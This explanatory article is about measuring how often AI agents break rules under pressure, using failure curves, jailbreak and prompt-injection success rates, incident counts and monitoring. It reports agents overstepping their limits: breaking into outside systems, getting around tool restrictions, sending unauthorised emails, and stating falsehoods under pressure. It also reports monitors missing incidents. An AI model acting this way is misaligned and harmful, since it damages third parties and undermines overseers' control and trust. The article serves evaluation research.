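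The choice of scenario could matter far more than an order. In two scenarios with nearly the same available actions, the agent checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote a report. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. The odds ratio is more than 40, but each scenario had only about two dozen runs.

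## Adversarial evaluation: measuring resistance by the attacker's effort

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the pressures before the test began. In an adversarial evaluation, an attacker (a person or a program) searches for an input that makes the system fail, and testers record how much effort the attacker needed. Researchers used this method earlier on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign".

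### Image classifiers, where pressure has a unit

A digital picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel, so we can measure the size of any change to it. A common measure is ‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. Researchers write ε for the largest change they allow. The accuracy at ε is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right after the most damaging change of size ε or less.

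Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change to picture x that causes an error, or zero if the classifier gets the unchanged picture wrong. Then:

1 − accuracy(ε) = share of pictures with r(x) ≤ ε

This is a failure curve in which ε is the pressure. The smallest change that causes failure on a picture, r(x), corresponds to an insect's lethal dose. If r(x) is 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 for five pictures, the failure rate is 20% with no change, 40% at ε = 0.4 and 60% at ε = 0.6. The threshold is the median r(x), 0.5.

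An attack that fools the classifier with a change of 0.7 shows that r(x) is at most 0.7, but a smaller change might also work. Researchers therefore also calculate a certified radius, within which they can prove that no change alters the answer. This is a lower bound on the true distance over which the answer stays the same, which *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) calls the robust radius.

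One way to get such a proof is the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A computer adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the simpler form of the certified radius in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) is:

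R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the same z that Bliss used to calculate his probits. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 if p is 90% and 1.16 if p is 99%. The guarantee applies only to the classifier with noise added, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty because p is estimated from a sample.

The certified accuracy at r is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At each attack size, attacks give a lower limit on the true failure rate and certificates give an upper limit. If attacks of size 0.5 fool the classifier on 30% of pictures, and the certified accuracy at 0.5 is 55%, the true failure rate at that size is between 30% and 45%. The tests of language models described below use only attacks, so they give only the lower limit.

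### Counting attempts

Evaluators measure the attacker's effort in attempts, hours of expert work or money because language has no equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change the pixels of an image. Counting changed words doesn't work, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction whose meaning would survive a complete rewrite.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent holds through one attempt with probability 1 − p. It holds through k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

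P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

This is a failure curve with the number of attempts as the pressure. If p is 1%, it crosses 50% at 69 attempts.

The formula assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. Compare an agent for which p is 1% on every request with one for which p is 2% on half of the requests and zero on the rest. An attacker picks a request at random and keeps trying it:

| Attempts | p = 1% for every request | p = 2% for half, zero for half |
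|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The second curve cannot rise above 50%, which a test with one attempt per request could not reveal. Whenever requests differ in vulnerability, repeated attempts on the same request succeed less often than the formula predicts from the average p. But if an agent handles 100 different requests, each drawn at random and attacked once, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in both cases.

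Testers can tell the two agents apart more easily if they run fewer requests more times each. If they run 10,000 requests twice each, the first agent will, on average, fail both times on one request and the second agent on two, a difference too small to detect. If they run 20 requests 1,000 times each, the first agent will fail about ten times on every request, while the second will fail about 20 times on some and never on others.

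The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and an attacker will do worse if the operator blocks their account after several attempts.

### Success by number of attempts in late 2026

Developers publish such figures mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in an email or other material that an agent reads as it works. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction.

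Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after 15, compared with 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

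Other tests involved many attempts at each scenario. An automated attacker made these attempts in the coding tests, while the web browsing test used attacks that professional testers had developed against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success, so the attempts formula can show how unevenly the model's weaknesses are spread. The fourth column below gives the expected number of scenarios with at least one success if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. The probes are an added safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

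| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Expected scenarios broken | Actual scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, no probes | 200 | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, with probes | 200 | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Web browsing, no safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

In all three tests, successful attacks were concentrated in fewer scenarios than if every scenario were equally vulnerable. An operator could therefore keep the agent away from the weak scenarios or add protection there.

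Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for the same 40 coding scenarios. Without probes, the attack success rate rose from 9.26% to 56.87% for Fable 5.1 and from 2.68% to 90.93% for Claude Opus 5, so Opus 5 went from being the more resistant of the two models to the less resistant. The amount of pressure that two hundred attempts put on a model therefore depends on the attacker.

These figures also depend on what testers count as the agent. Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself without a failure. The 56.87% therefore fairly describes the product in that test but not the new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported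 results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included.

Some developers still publish a single rate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which try to get past a model's safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts at the same request will succeed 59% of the time. If 8.5% of the requests always get through and the others never do, retrying doesn't help.

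### Hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful requests. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months for some models. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports a roughly 40-fold improvement, though the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

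The time it takes to make a model break its rules depends on the rule. Davies reports that the experts needed about 5 hours with one model for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories.

A single breaking time is also a noisy measurement. If the chance of success stays constant from minute to minute, one success after 5 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time of 1.4 to almost 200 hours. Testing with several independent teams would narrow this range, but a team that has already found a method cannot repeat the test from scratch on the same model.

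A test that ends without a break is censored, meaning it shows only that a break would have taken longer than the test. Anthropic reports that the contractor Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, with more than 6,500 requests, and found no universal jailbreak. Assuming, as before, a constant chance of success per hour, we can be 95% confident that testers of similar skill would need at least about 25 hours on average to find one.

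Evaluators who measure effort by its cost can combine cheap automated attempts with expensive ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimates are $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

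If an attempt costs $2 and one in 50 succeeds, a success costs $100 on average. Cheaper computing would lower that figure even if the model stayed the same. The attacker's skill also matters. For some models, FAR.AI found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks with expert knowledge as without it.

GPT-5.6 Sol did well on this measure even though it refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's own test. The two results can both be right because OpenAI gives the 59% as evidence about the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the model together with its filters and monitors. FAR.AI also required a single attack method to work on most requests.

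### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Testers may want to predict what happens with more attempts at the same requests, or with many more requests than they can test.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how the chance of getting at least one correct answer to a problem changes with the number of attempts, k. The paper warns against fitting a line through the success rates at different values of k, because those rates come from the same samples and are not independent. The alternative is to estimate how p, the chance that a single answer is correct, varies between problems, for instance with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

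The choice of curve can change the forecast considerably. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for prompt injection of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time. If the chance instead varied between scenarios according to a beta distribution that matches the first two figures, the forecast would be about 85%, still far too high. Scenarios in which the attacks never work would explain the gap, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish them from scenarios in which the attacks rarely work.

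More requests are the subject of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. If n queries have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The few queries with the highest probabilities often contribute most of this risk, and a small test probably won't include them. Jones and colleagues forecast them as follows:

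1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each, even if no sampled answer was harmful.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries.

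On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log p, in base 10, has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the probability is 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

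Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, versus 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but just counting harmful answers would often have given an estimate of zero.

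The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so they vary with the sample. They also assume that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, which is false if attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while a widely used model may handle billions. Estimating tiny probabilities by repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a method that samples adaptively among a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Such forecasts could use the method's estimates.

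### An opponent who searches and a deadline that does not

An adaptive attacker uses each refusal to choose the next attempt. Ordinary workplace pressure is less responsive. A manager may repeat or strengthen a demand after an agent refuses to break a rule, but rarely tries thousands of versions to find one that works, and the wording of a deadline stays the same. PropensityBench, which is presented as a stress test rather than an attack, also applies pressure in escalating steps written in advance.

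Let q(s) be the probability that the agent breaks a rule in situation s. A test of ordinary use estimates the average of q(s), weighted by how often each situation arises. An adversarial test with an ideal attacker would find the maximum of q(s) over all the situations the attacker can create.

If the worst situation an attacker could create had a 1% failure rate, the rate in ordinary use would be at most 1%, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. This assumes the attacker could also create every situation that arises in ordinary use. But a real attacker may miss the worst situation, so a failed search doesn't guarantee that the ordinary failure rate is low. Nor does a successful search show that failures are common in ordinary use, because the situation it found may never arise there. Jones and colleagues make both points about methods that search for a behaviour.

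An agent's failure rate in ordinary work limits how common dangerous situations can be there. If the agent fails in 0.1% of ordinary situations, at most 0.2% of them can have a failure probability of 50% or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. This limit gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one dangerous situation and can also create situations that never occur in ordinary work.

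Attack tests can also exaggerate the danger from real attackers. Anthropic points out that Gray Swan's attacker trained on the scenarios in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But Anthropic also warns that tests with a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model that resists those attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

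Resistance to attackers may not carry over to other pressures. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in an email is obeying someone it shouldn't, while one that falsifies a report to meet a deadline is trying to please the person it works for. The system card for Fable 5.1 describes it as the Fable model most resistant to prompt injection. Without the added safeguards, however, the model was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed system prompts that asked it to state things it knew to be false.

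For ordinary pressure at large scale, the most useful worst case may be the worst of n situations drawn from real work. Jones and colleagues tried something close to this with 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, none written to provoke misconduct. They forecast the highest probability, across all the prompts, that the model would choose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying action. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The model always chose between two written answers, so the forecasts still need testing on agents that act with tools.

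## Incidents in real use and how often strong pressure arises

An agent's failure rate in use depends on its failure curve and, as with Agent B, on how often strong pressure arises. Earthquake engineers likewise consider a building's fragility curve and how often strong shaking occurs at its site.

### Multiplying the curve by the frequency

Eads, Miranda and their co-authors combine the two in *Improved Estimation of Collapse Risk for Structures in Seismic Regions* (2012). They calculate the average number of collapses per year as:

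λ꜀ = ∫ P(collapse | x) · |dλ(x)|

P(collapse | x) is the fragility curve, and λ(x) is the average number of times a year that shaking at the site exceeds intensity x. |dλ(x)| is therefore the yearly frequency of shaking in a narrow band around x. A computer multiplies the chance of collapse in each band by that band's frequency and adds up the results.

Eads and colleagues calculated the collapse risk of a four-storey steel office building near Los Angeles with a median capacity of 0.96 g. They estimated 0.00034 collapses a year, or a 1.7% chance of collapse over 50 years. Shaking of around 0.65 g contributed most to the risk, although it has only a 16% chance of causing collapse. Intensities below the median capacity accounted for 73% of the risk, because stronger shaking is more destructive but much rarer. The researchers report the same pattern for many other structures and sites.

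For an agent, the integral becomes a sum over pressure levels. Suppose it faces three:

| Pressure | Share of tasks | Chance of a violation | Violations per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 0.01% | 95 |
| Medium | 4.9% | 1% | 490 |
| High | 0.1% | 30% | 300 |
| All tasks | 100% | 0.0885% | 885 |

Medium pressure causes 55% of the violations. The agent is 30 times as likely to break its rules under high pressure as under medium pressure, but it encounters medium pressure 49 times as often. A benchmark with equal numbers of runs at each pressure level would give a failure rate of 10.3%, more than 100 times the rate in real use.

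The total depends heavily on the frequencies. Each row below uses the same agent and the same failure curve, and low pressure makes up the remaining tasks:

| Medium pressure | High pressure | Violations per million tasks | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 0.1% | 885 | Medium (55%) |
| 4.9% | 1% | 3,584 | High (84%) |
| 4.9% | 0.01% | 615 | Medium (80%) |
| 49% | 0.1% | 5,251 | Medium (93%) |
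| 0.49% | 0.1% | 448 | High (67%) |

Two companies could install this agent and see failure rates that differ by a factor of nearly 12.

The calculation also shows which levels are most useful to test. Eads and colleagues propose analysing a building at two intensities, chosen so that about 35% of the estimated risk lies below one and about 90% below the other. In their example, this gave a more certain estimate of the collapse rate than incremental dynamic analysis with the same number of simulations. Similarly, testers of the agent above would learn more about its failure rate in use by adding runs at medium and high pressure than by adding a fourth, more extreme level that rarely occurs.

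Engineers also work backwards from a target level of risk. Clemett (2023), in *Evaluation of typology‐specific fragility curves used for risk‐targeted seismic*, describes maps that show how strong a ground motion a building must be designed for to keep its yearly rate of collapse at a chosen target. An operator who wants fewer than 600 violations per million tasks can do the same. Handing every high-pressure task to a person would reduce violations from 885 to 585 per million tasks and give people 1,000 extra tasks per million. Preventing the same 300 violations at medium pressure would mean handing over 30,000 tasks. Medium pressure causes more of the violations, but handing over high-pressure tasks prevents far more violations per task, provided the operator can recognise those tasks.

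A realistic sum might need to include more than one variable. *Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) adapts the seismic method to electricity grids, where the sudden loss of a power station can push the grid's frequency out of its safe range. It adds up contributions from about 51,000 combinations of 51 possible sources of loss, a range of loss sizes and 50 states of the grid. It includes the grid's state because a loss that is harmless on one day can be serious on another. For agents, the sum could likewise include the kind of pressure, its level and which safeguards were running.

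### Measuring how often pressure occurs

Seismologists use long records of earthquakes to estimate how often the ground shakes. The nearest equivalent for agents is a log of past tasks, in which people or a language model label how much pressure the agent was under in each one. No AI developer appears to have published such a log.

Rare levels of pressure are the hardest to measure. If 0.1% of tasks involve high pressure, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 100,000 will contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

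Labelling errors distort the forecast even more. Suppose a program recognises every high-pressure task but also mislabels 1% of the low-pressure ones as high. It will report that high pressure occurs in 1.05% of tasks, about ten times the true figure, because low-pressure tasks are so common that the mislabelled ones far outnumber the real high-pressure ones. The forecast for high pressure would then rise from 300 violations per million to 3,150. Checking a sample of the flagged tasks by hand would reveal the mislabelling.

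How often an agent faces strong pressure can change quickly. A company may set most of its deadlines at the end of a quarter, or a manager may start to push harder after learning that the agent sometimes refuses.

### The pressure behind known incidents

In most of the incidents that developers have described, the model's route to a goal was blocked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) found that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. The cases found so far caused minimal harm.

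This kind of pressure could be graded by what the agent could still do within the rules. The data might have been free elsewhere, available only for a fee that the agent could ask its user to pay, or not available at all. Fees could also be compared by amount. But Anthropic grouped the cases by what Claude did and withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders cannot grade them. In one group, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, which fits poorly with the idea of a blocked route.

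Earlier disclosures are even less informative. NDTV quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks "in some rare instances" and aggressively acquired authentication tokens during an internal pilot. The pressure was presumably to finish the task, but "some rare instances" is too vague to provide either the pressure level or the failure rate needed to plot a failure curve.

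The best-documented cases come from cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems while looking for a hidden piece of data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, the model broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort the task. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. The pressure again came from having no permitted way to complete the task, and in one case the lack of a way to stop made it worse.

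Nobody had graded that pressure in advance, but researchers at Anthropic later used the surviving transcripts to restart the models from points within the incidents and change the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. These experiments varied the reasons to stop, but the same method could vary sources of pressure, such as a deadline or the number of permitted routes left. That would produce a failure curve that starts from a situation an agent really encountered.

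METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked another company during a test seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. The prospect of a good score can therefore be a source of pressure.

The largest collection of cases is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, with 44 in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. A language model does part of the grading from a written rubric, and a third scale for pressure could work the same way. That scale would need better records, though, since METR notes that many public accounts contain very little information. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to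 establish the conditions at the time and which safeguards were active. A useful record of pressure would also include the deadline, any threat, who gave the order and which permitted options were left.

### Incidents without a denominator

A collection of incidents can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the comparable tasks in which the agent kept its rules. Suppose 40 of 50 known incidents involved a blocked route. If 80% of all tasks have a blocked route, the failure rate was the same with and without a block. If 10% do, the failure rate was 36 times as high with a block as without one.

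Even a developer that searches all its records has to decide which tasks count as comparable. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four, or one in 120 million. The wider search included many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so the rate fell by a factor of more than 2,500 with no change in the agents' behaviour. Neither total is the number of runs in which an agent faced the same pressure as in the incidents.

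The failure rate was far higher in a simulated version of the exercise, where Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One would expect a much higher rate under these conditions if the situation is rare but dangerous. But the simulated rates may not hold outside a test, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated.

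The total number of runs is known for one group of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21% (95% interval about 11% to 35%, if the runs were independent). This is a single failure rate from one exercise, and nobody measured the pressure, so it cannot show how the rate would change if the exercise were easier or the agent had a simple way to give up.

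### What monitoring adds

Automated monitoring can be used to estimate how often incidents occur, because it checks ordinary transcripts as well as suspicious ones. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives upper limits from such monitoring. Claude circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and was clearly dishonest or transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%.

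A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in a task. If 0.01% of completions contained a violation and each task took 200 completions, up to about 2% of tasks would contain at least one violation. An operator who wants to know how often tasks go wrong needs the rate per task.

These figures also average over every level of pressure. The monitor could have separated the levels with little extra work by recording, for each task, whether the agent faced a deadline, a threat or a blocked route. Those labels would show how often each level occurs and how often agents fail at that level.

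Searches and monitors also miss violations. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cybersecurity incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In the company's tests, monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness failed to catch the Claude Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

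If a monitor misses the same share of violations at every pressure level, the measured failure rates will be too low, but the ratios between them will be correct. But pressure may also make violations harder to spot. In MemeEconomy, GPT-5.1 mentioned the harm in its choices less often under pressure. Suppose the true failure rates are 1% at medium pressure and 30% at high pressure, and a monitor catches 90% of violations at medium pressure but only half at high pressure. The measured rates will be 0.9% and 15%, so the agent will look much less sensitive to pressure than it is.

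Safeguards can also hide failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action and ends the task. If the operator doesn't record each blocked attempt as a violation, installing such a classifier will make the agent appear better behaved.

The public sees only what companies choose to disclose. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which companies publish incidents more than whose agents cause them. METR accepts that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

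### When no violation has occurred

As with Claude Sonnet 4.6's 90 answers without a failure, a clean record puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent tasks without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

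p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs with no detected violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 violations per million tasks. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% takes 30,000. If a monitor catches only half of all violations, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n, where n is the number of clean runs.

The agent in the worked example would commit about 885 violations per million tasks in ordinary use, so it would have a 77% chance of completing 300 tasks without one. There is a 74% chance that none of those 300 tasks would be high-pressure. An agent can therefore complete a trial in ordinary use without a violation even if it breaks its rules in almost every high-pressure situation.

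Testing each level separately solves that problem but makes the violation rate at low pressure hard to estimate. If 300 low-pressure runs produce no violations, the upper limit on the rate is still 1%, which allows 9,500 violations per million tasks from low pressure alone, more than ten times the example's total. Few testers will run the tens of thousands of low-pressure cases needed for a better estimate, but ordinary use provides them. A million monitored tasks would include 950,000 at low pressure, with about 95 violations, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

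Tests are a better way than monitoring real use to measure the failure rate under high pressure. An operator with 10,000 monitored tasks will have seen only about ten high-pressure ones, while 300 test runs at that level would measure a 30% failure rate with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Real use can supply the low-pressure part of a curve of failure rate against pressure, and tests can supply the high-pressure part, if test pressure affects the agent as real pressure does.

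## What a scale of pressure would have to capture

An operator can combine low-pressure results from real use with high-pressure results from tests only if pressure is measured on the same scale in both. Testers have to build that scale themselves, even though the levels have no natural spacing, pressure comes in several kinds, and the agent may not treat the pressure as real.

### Spacing the levels

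Suppose an agent must get approval before it pays an invoice, and approval takes four hours. A tester shortens the payment deadline in four steps and finds failure rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 70% and 80%. The last three columns show how fast the failure rate rises, in percentage points, on three scales.

| Step | Failure rate | Per level | Per day removed | Per halving of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
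| 8 weeks to 4 weeks | 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 4 weeks to 2 weeks | 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 2 weeks to 1 day | 20% to 70% | 50 | 3.8 | 13 |
| 1 day to 12 hours | 70% to 80% | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The curve changes sharply between two weeks and one day when plotted against the level number, but it is steepest between one day and 12 hours when plotted against days. It shows no real sharp change when plotted against halvings of the time, because going from two weeks to one day takes nearly four halvings.

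A scale is ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning, and interval if equal distances also stand for equal amounts. Most pressure levels in tests of agents are ordinal, so a slope "per level" depends on how the tester spaced them. The exact threshold also depends on the spacing. Linear interpolation between the two neighbouring points gives a threshold of 6.2 days on the scale of days and 2.9 days on the scale of halvings.

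The order of the levels, the failure rate at each one, and the step at which the failure rate passes 50% (here between two weeks and one day) don't depend on how far apart the levels are placed. Neither do comparisons between agents that faced the same levels. If the step from two weeks to one day multiplies one agent's odds of a violation by 9 and another's by 2, the first agent reacted more strongly to it.

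Testers can try to turn an ordinal scale into an interval one by using test results to space the levels, so that equal distances multiply the odds of a violation by the same factor. Item response theory does this when it estimates a difficulty for each level. The right spacing can make any single agent's rising curve logistic, so a good fit for one agent is not evidence that the scale is interval. Testers can check the spacing by seeing whether it also makes other agents' curves logistic. Even then, the distances depend on the logistic formula, and a different S-shaped curve would give somewhat different distances.

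A scale can even put its levels of pressure in the wrong order. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how much a user's opposing opinion shifts models' answers to moral questions, and varied how confident the user claimed to be. Such opinions affected nine models, and in four of them the effect did not consistently grow with the user's confidence. GPT-5 mini shifted most at the middle level of confidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted less with each increase. Rewording one hedged objection also changed its effect on Claude Sonnet 5 by 20 percentage points. Testers should therefore confirm the order of their levels on several agents, with more than one wording, before they fit a curve.

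### Whether deadlines and threats belong on one scale

Incentives, threats and deadlines change what the agent stands to gain or lose. Blocking a route removes the permitted way to reach the goal. Authority and persuasion can change what the agent believes about the rule, for example when a manager claims that the legal department has approved an exception. Changing the agent's permissions changes the rule itself, so an act that broke the rule at one level may be allowed at the next. Permissions therefore don't belong on a scale of pressure, and a tester should keep them the same at every level.

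The simplest way to compare the remaining kinds is to treat two pressures as equal if they produce the same failure rate. Take three agents:

| | One-day deadline | 12-hour deadline | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent E | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent F | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent G | 35% | 60% | 20% |

The threat affects Agent E as much as a 12-hour deadline does. If both pressures lie on one scale, they must also be equal for every other agent, however resistant it is. They are equal for Agent F, but the threat affects Agent G less than even the one-day deadline does, so no single position for the threat fits all three agents. This check requires no assumption about spacing on the scale, but it needs many runs. If two pressures both have a true failure rate of 30%, their measured rates will typically differ by six or seven percentage points by chance with 100 runs of each.

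Another way is to compare pressures in pairs. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each pressure a strength s and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Here "i beats j" can mean that a rater judges the rule harder to keep in situation i than in situation j. It can also mean that an agent, run once in each situation, broke the rule in i but not in j. Pairs of runs with the same outcome in both situations are left out. In the Rasch model, the number of pairs in which i beats j, divided by the number in which j beats i, estimates exp(bᵢ − bⱼ), where b is a situation's difficulty, and the agent's own resistance cancels out.

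Suppose an agent gives way only to the threat in 45 pairs and only to the deadline in 15, a ratio of 3. In pairs that compare the deadline with a superior's order, it gives way only to the deadline in 30 and only to the order in 20, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios, the model predicts a ratio of 4.5 between the threat and the order. So when the agent gives way to only one of those two, it should be the threat 82% of the time. If it is usually the order instead, the three pressures have no common scale, because the threat ranks above the deadline and the deadline above the order, yet the order ranks above the threat.

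Asking a model to rate pressures takes less work than testing how it behaves under them, but the ratings may not match its behaviour. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) asked six models to rank kinds of authority. The rankings were stable only at the top and bottom, and one model's ranking could differ from its choices when two authorities conflicted. The study therefore used the rankings to design its scenarios, not to measure how much authority each figure had.

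There is a good case for a single scale. Six kinds of pressure at five levels make 30 conditions, even before combining any, and few testers can run each one enough times. Real situations often mix several pressures, and an operator deciding whether to hand a task to a person needs one number to act on. A pressure index could combine kinds of pressure that have no common unit by weighting each according to how often it arises, as a price index weights goods by how much people spend on them. The six kinds in PropensityBench had similar average effects, which gives some support to merging them.

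A single scale fails when agents respond differently to the same pressure. Kawarada and colleagues found that the offer of a bonus made people break company rules more often but made Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 break them less often. On a single scale, a bonus would need a positive value for people and a negative one for these models. A profile with a separate curve for each kind of pressure is more accurate in such cases. Testers could start with a profile and merge only the kinds of pressure that remain equivalent across agents.

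### Whether the agent noticed and believed the pressure

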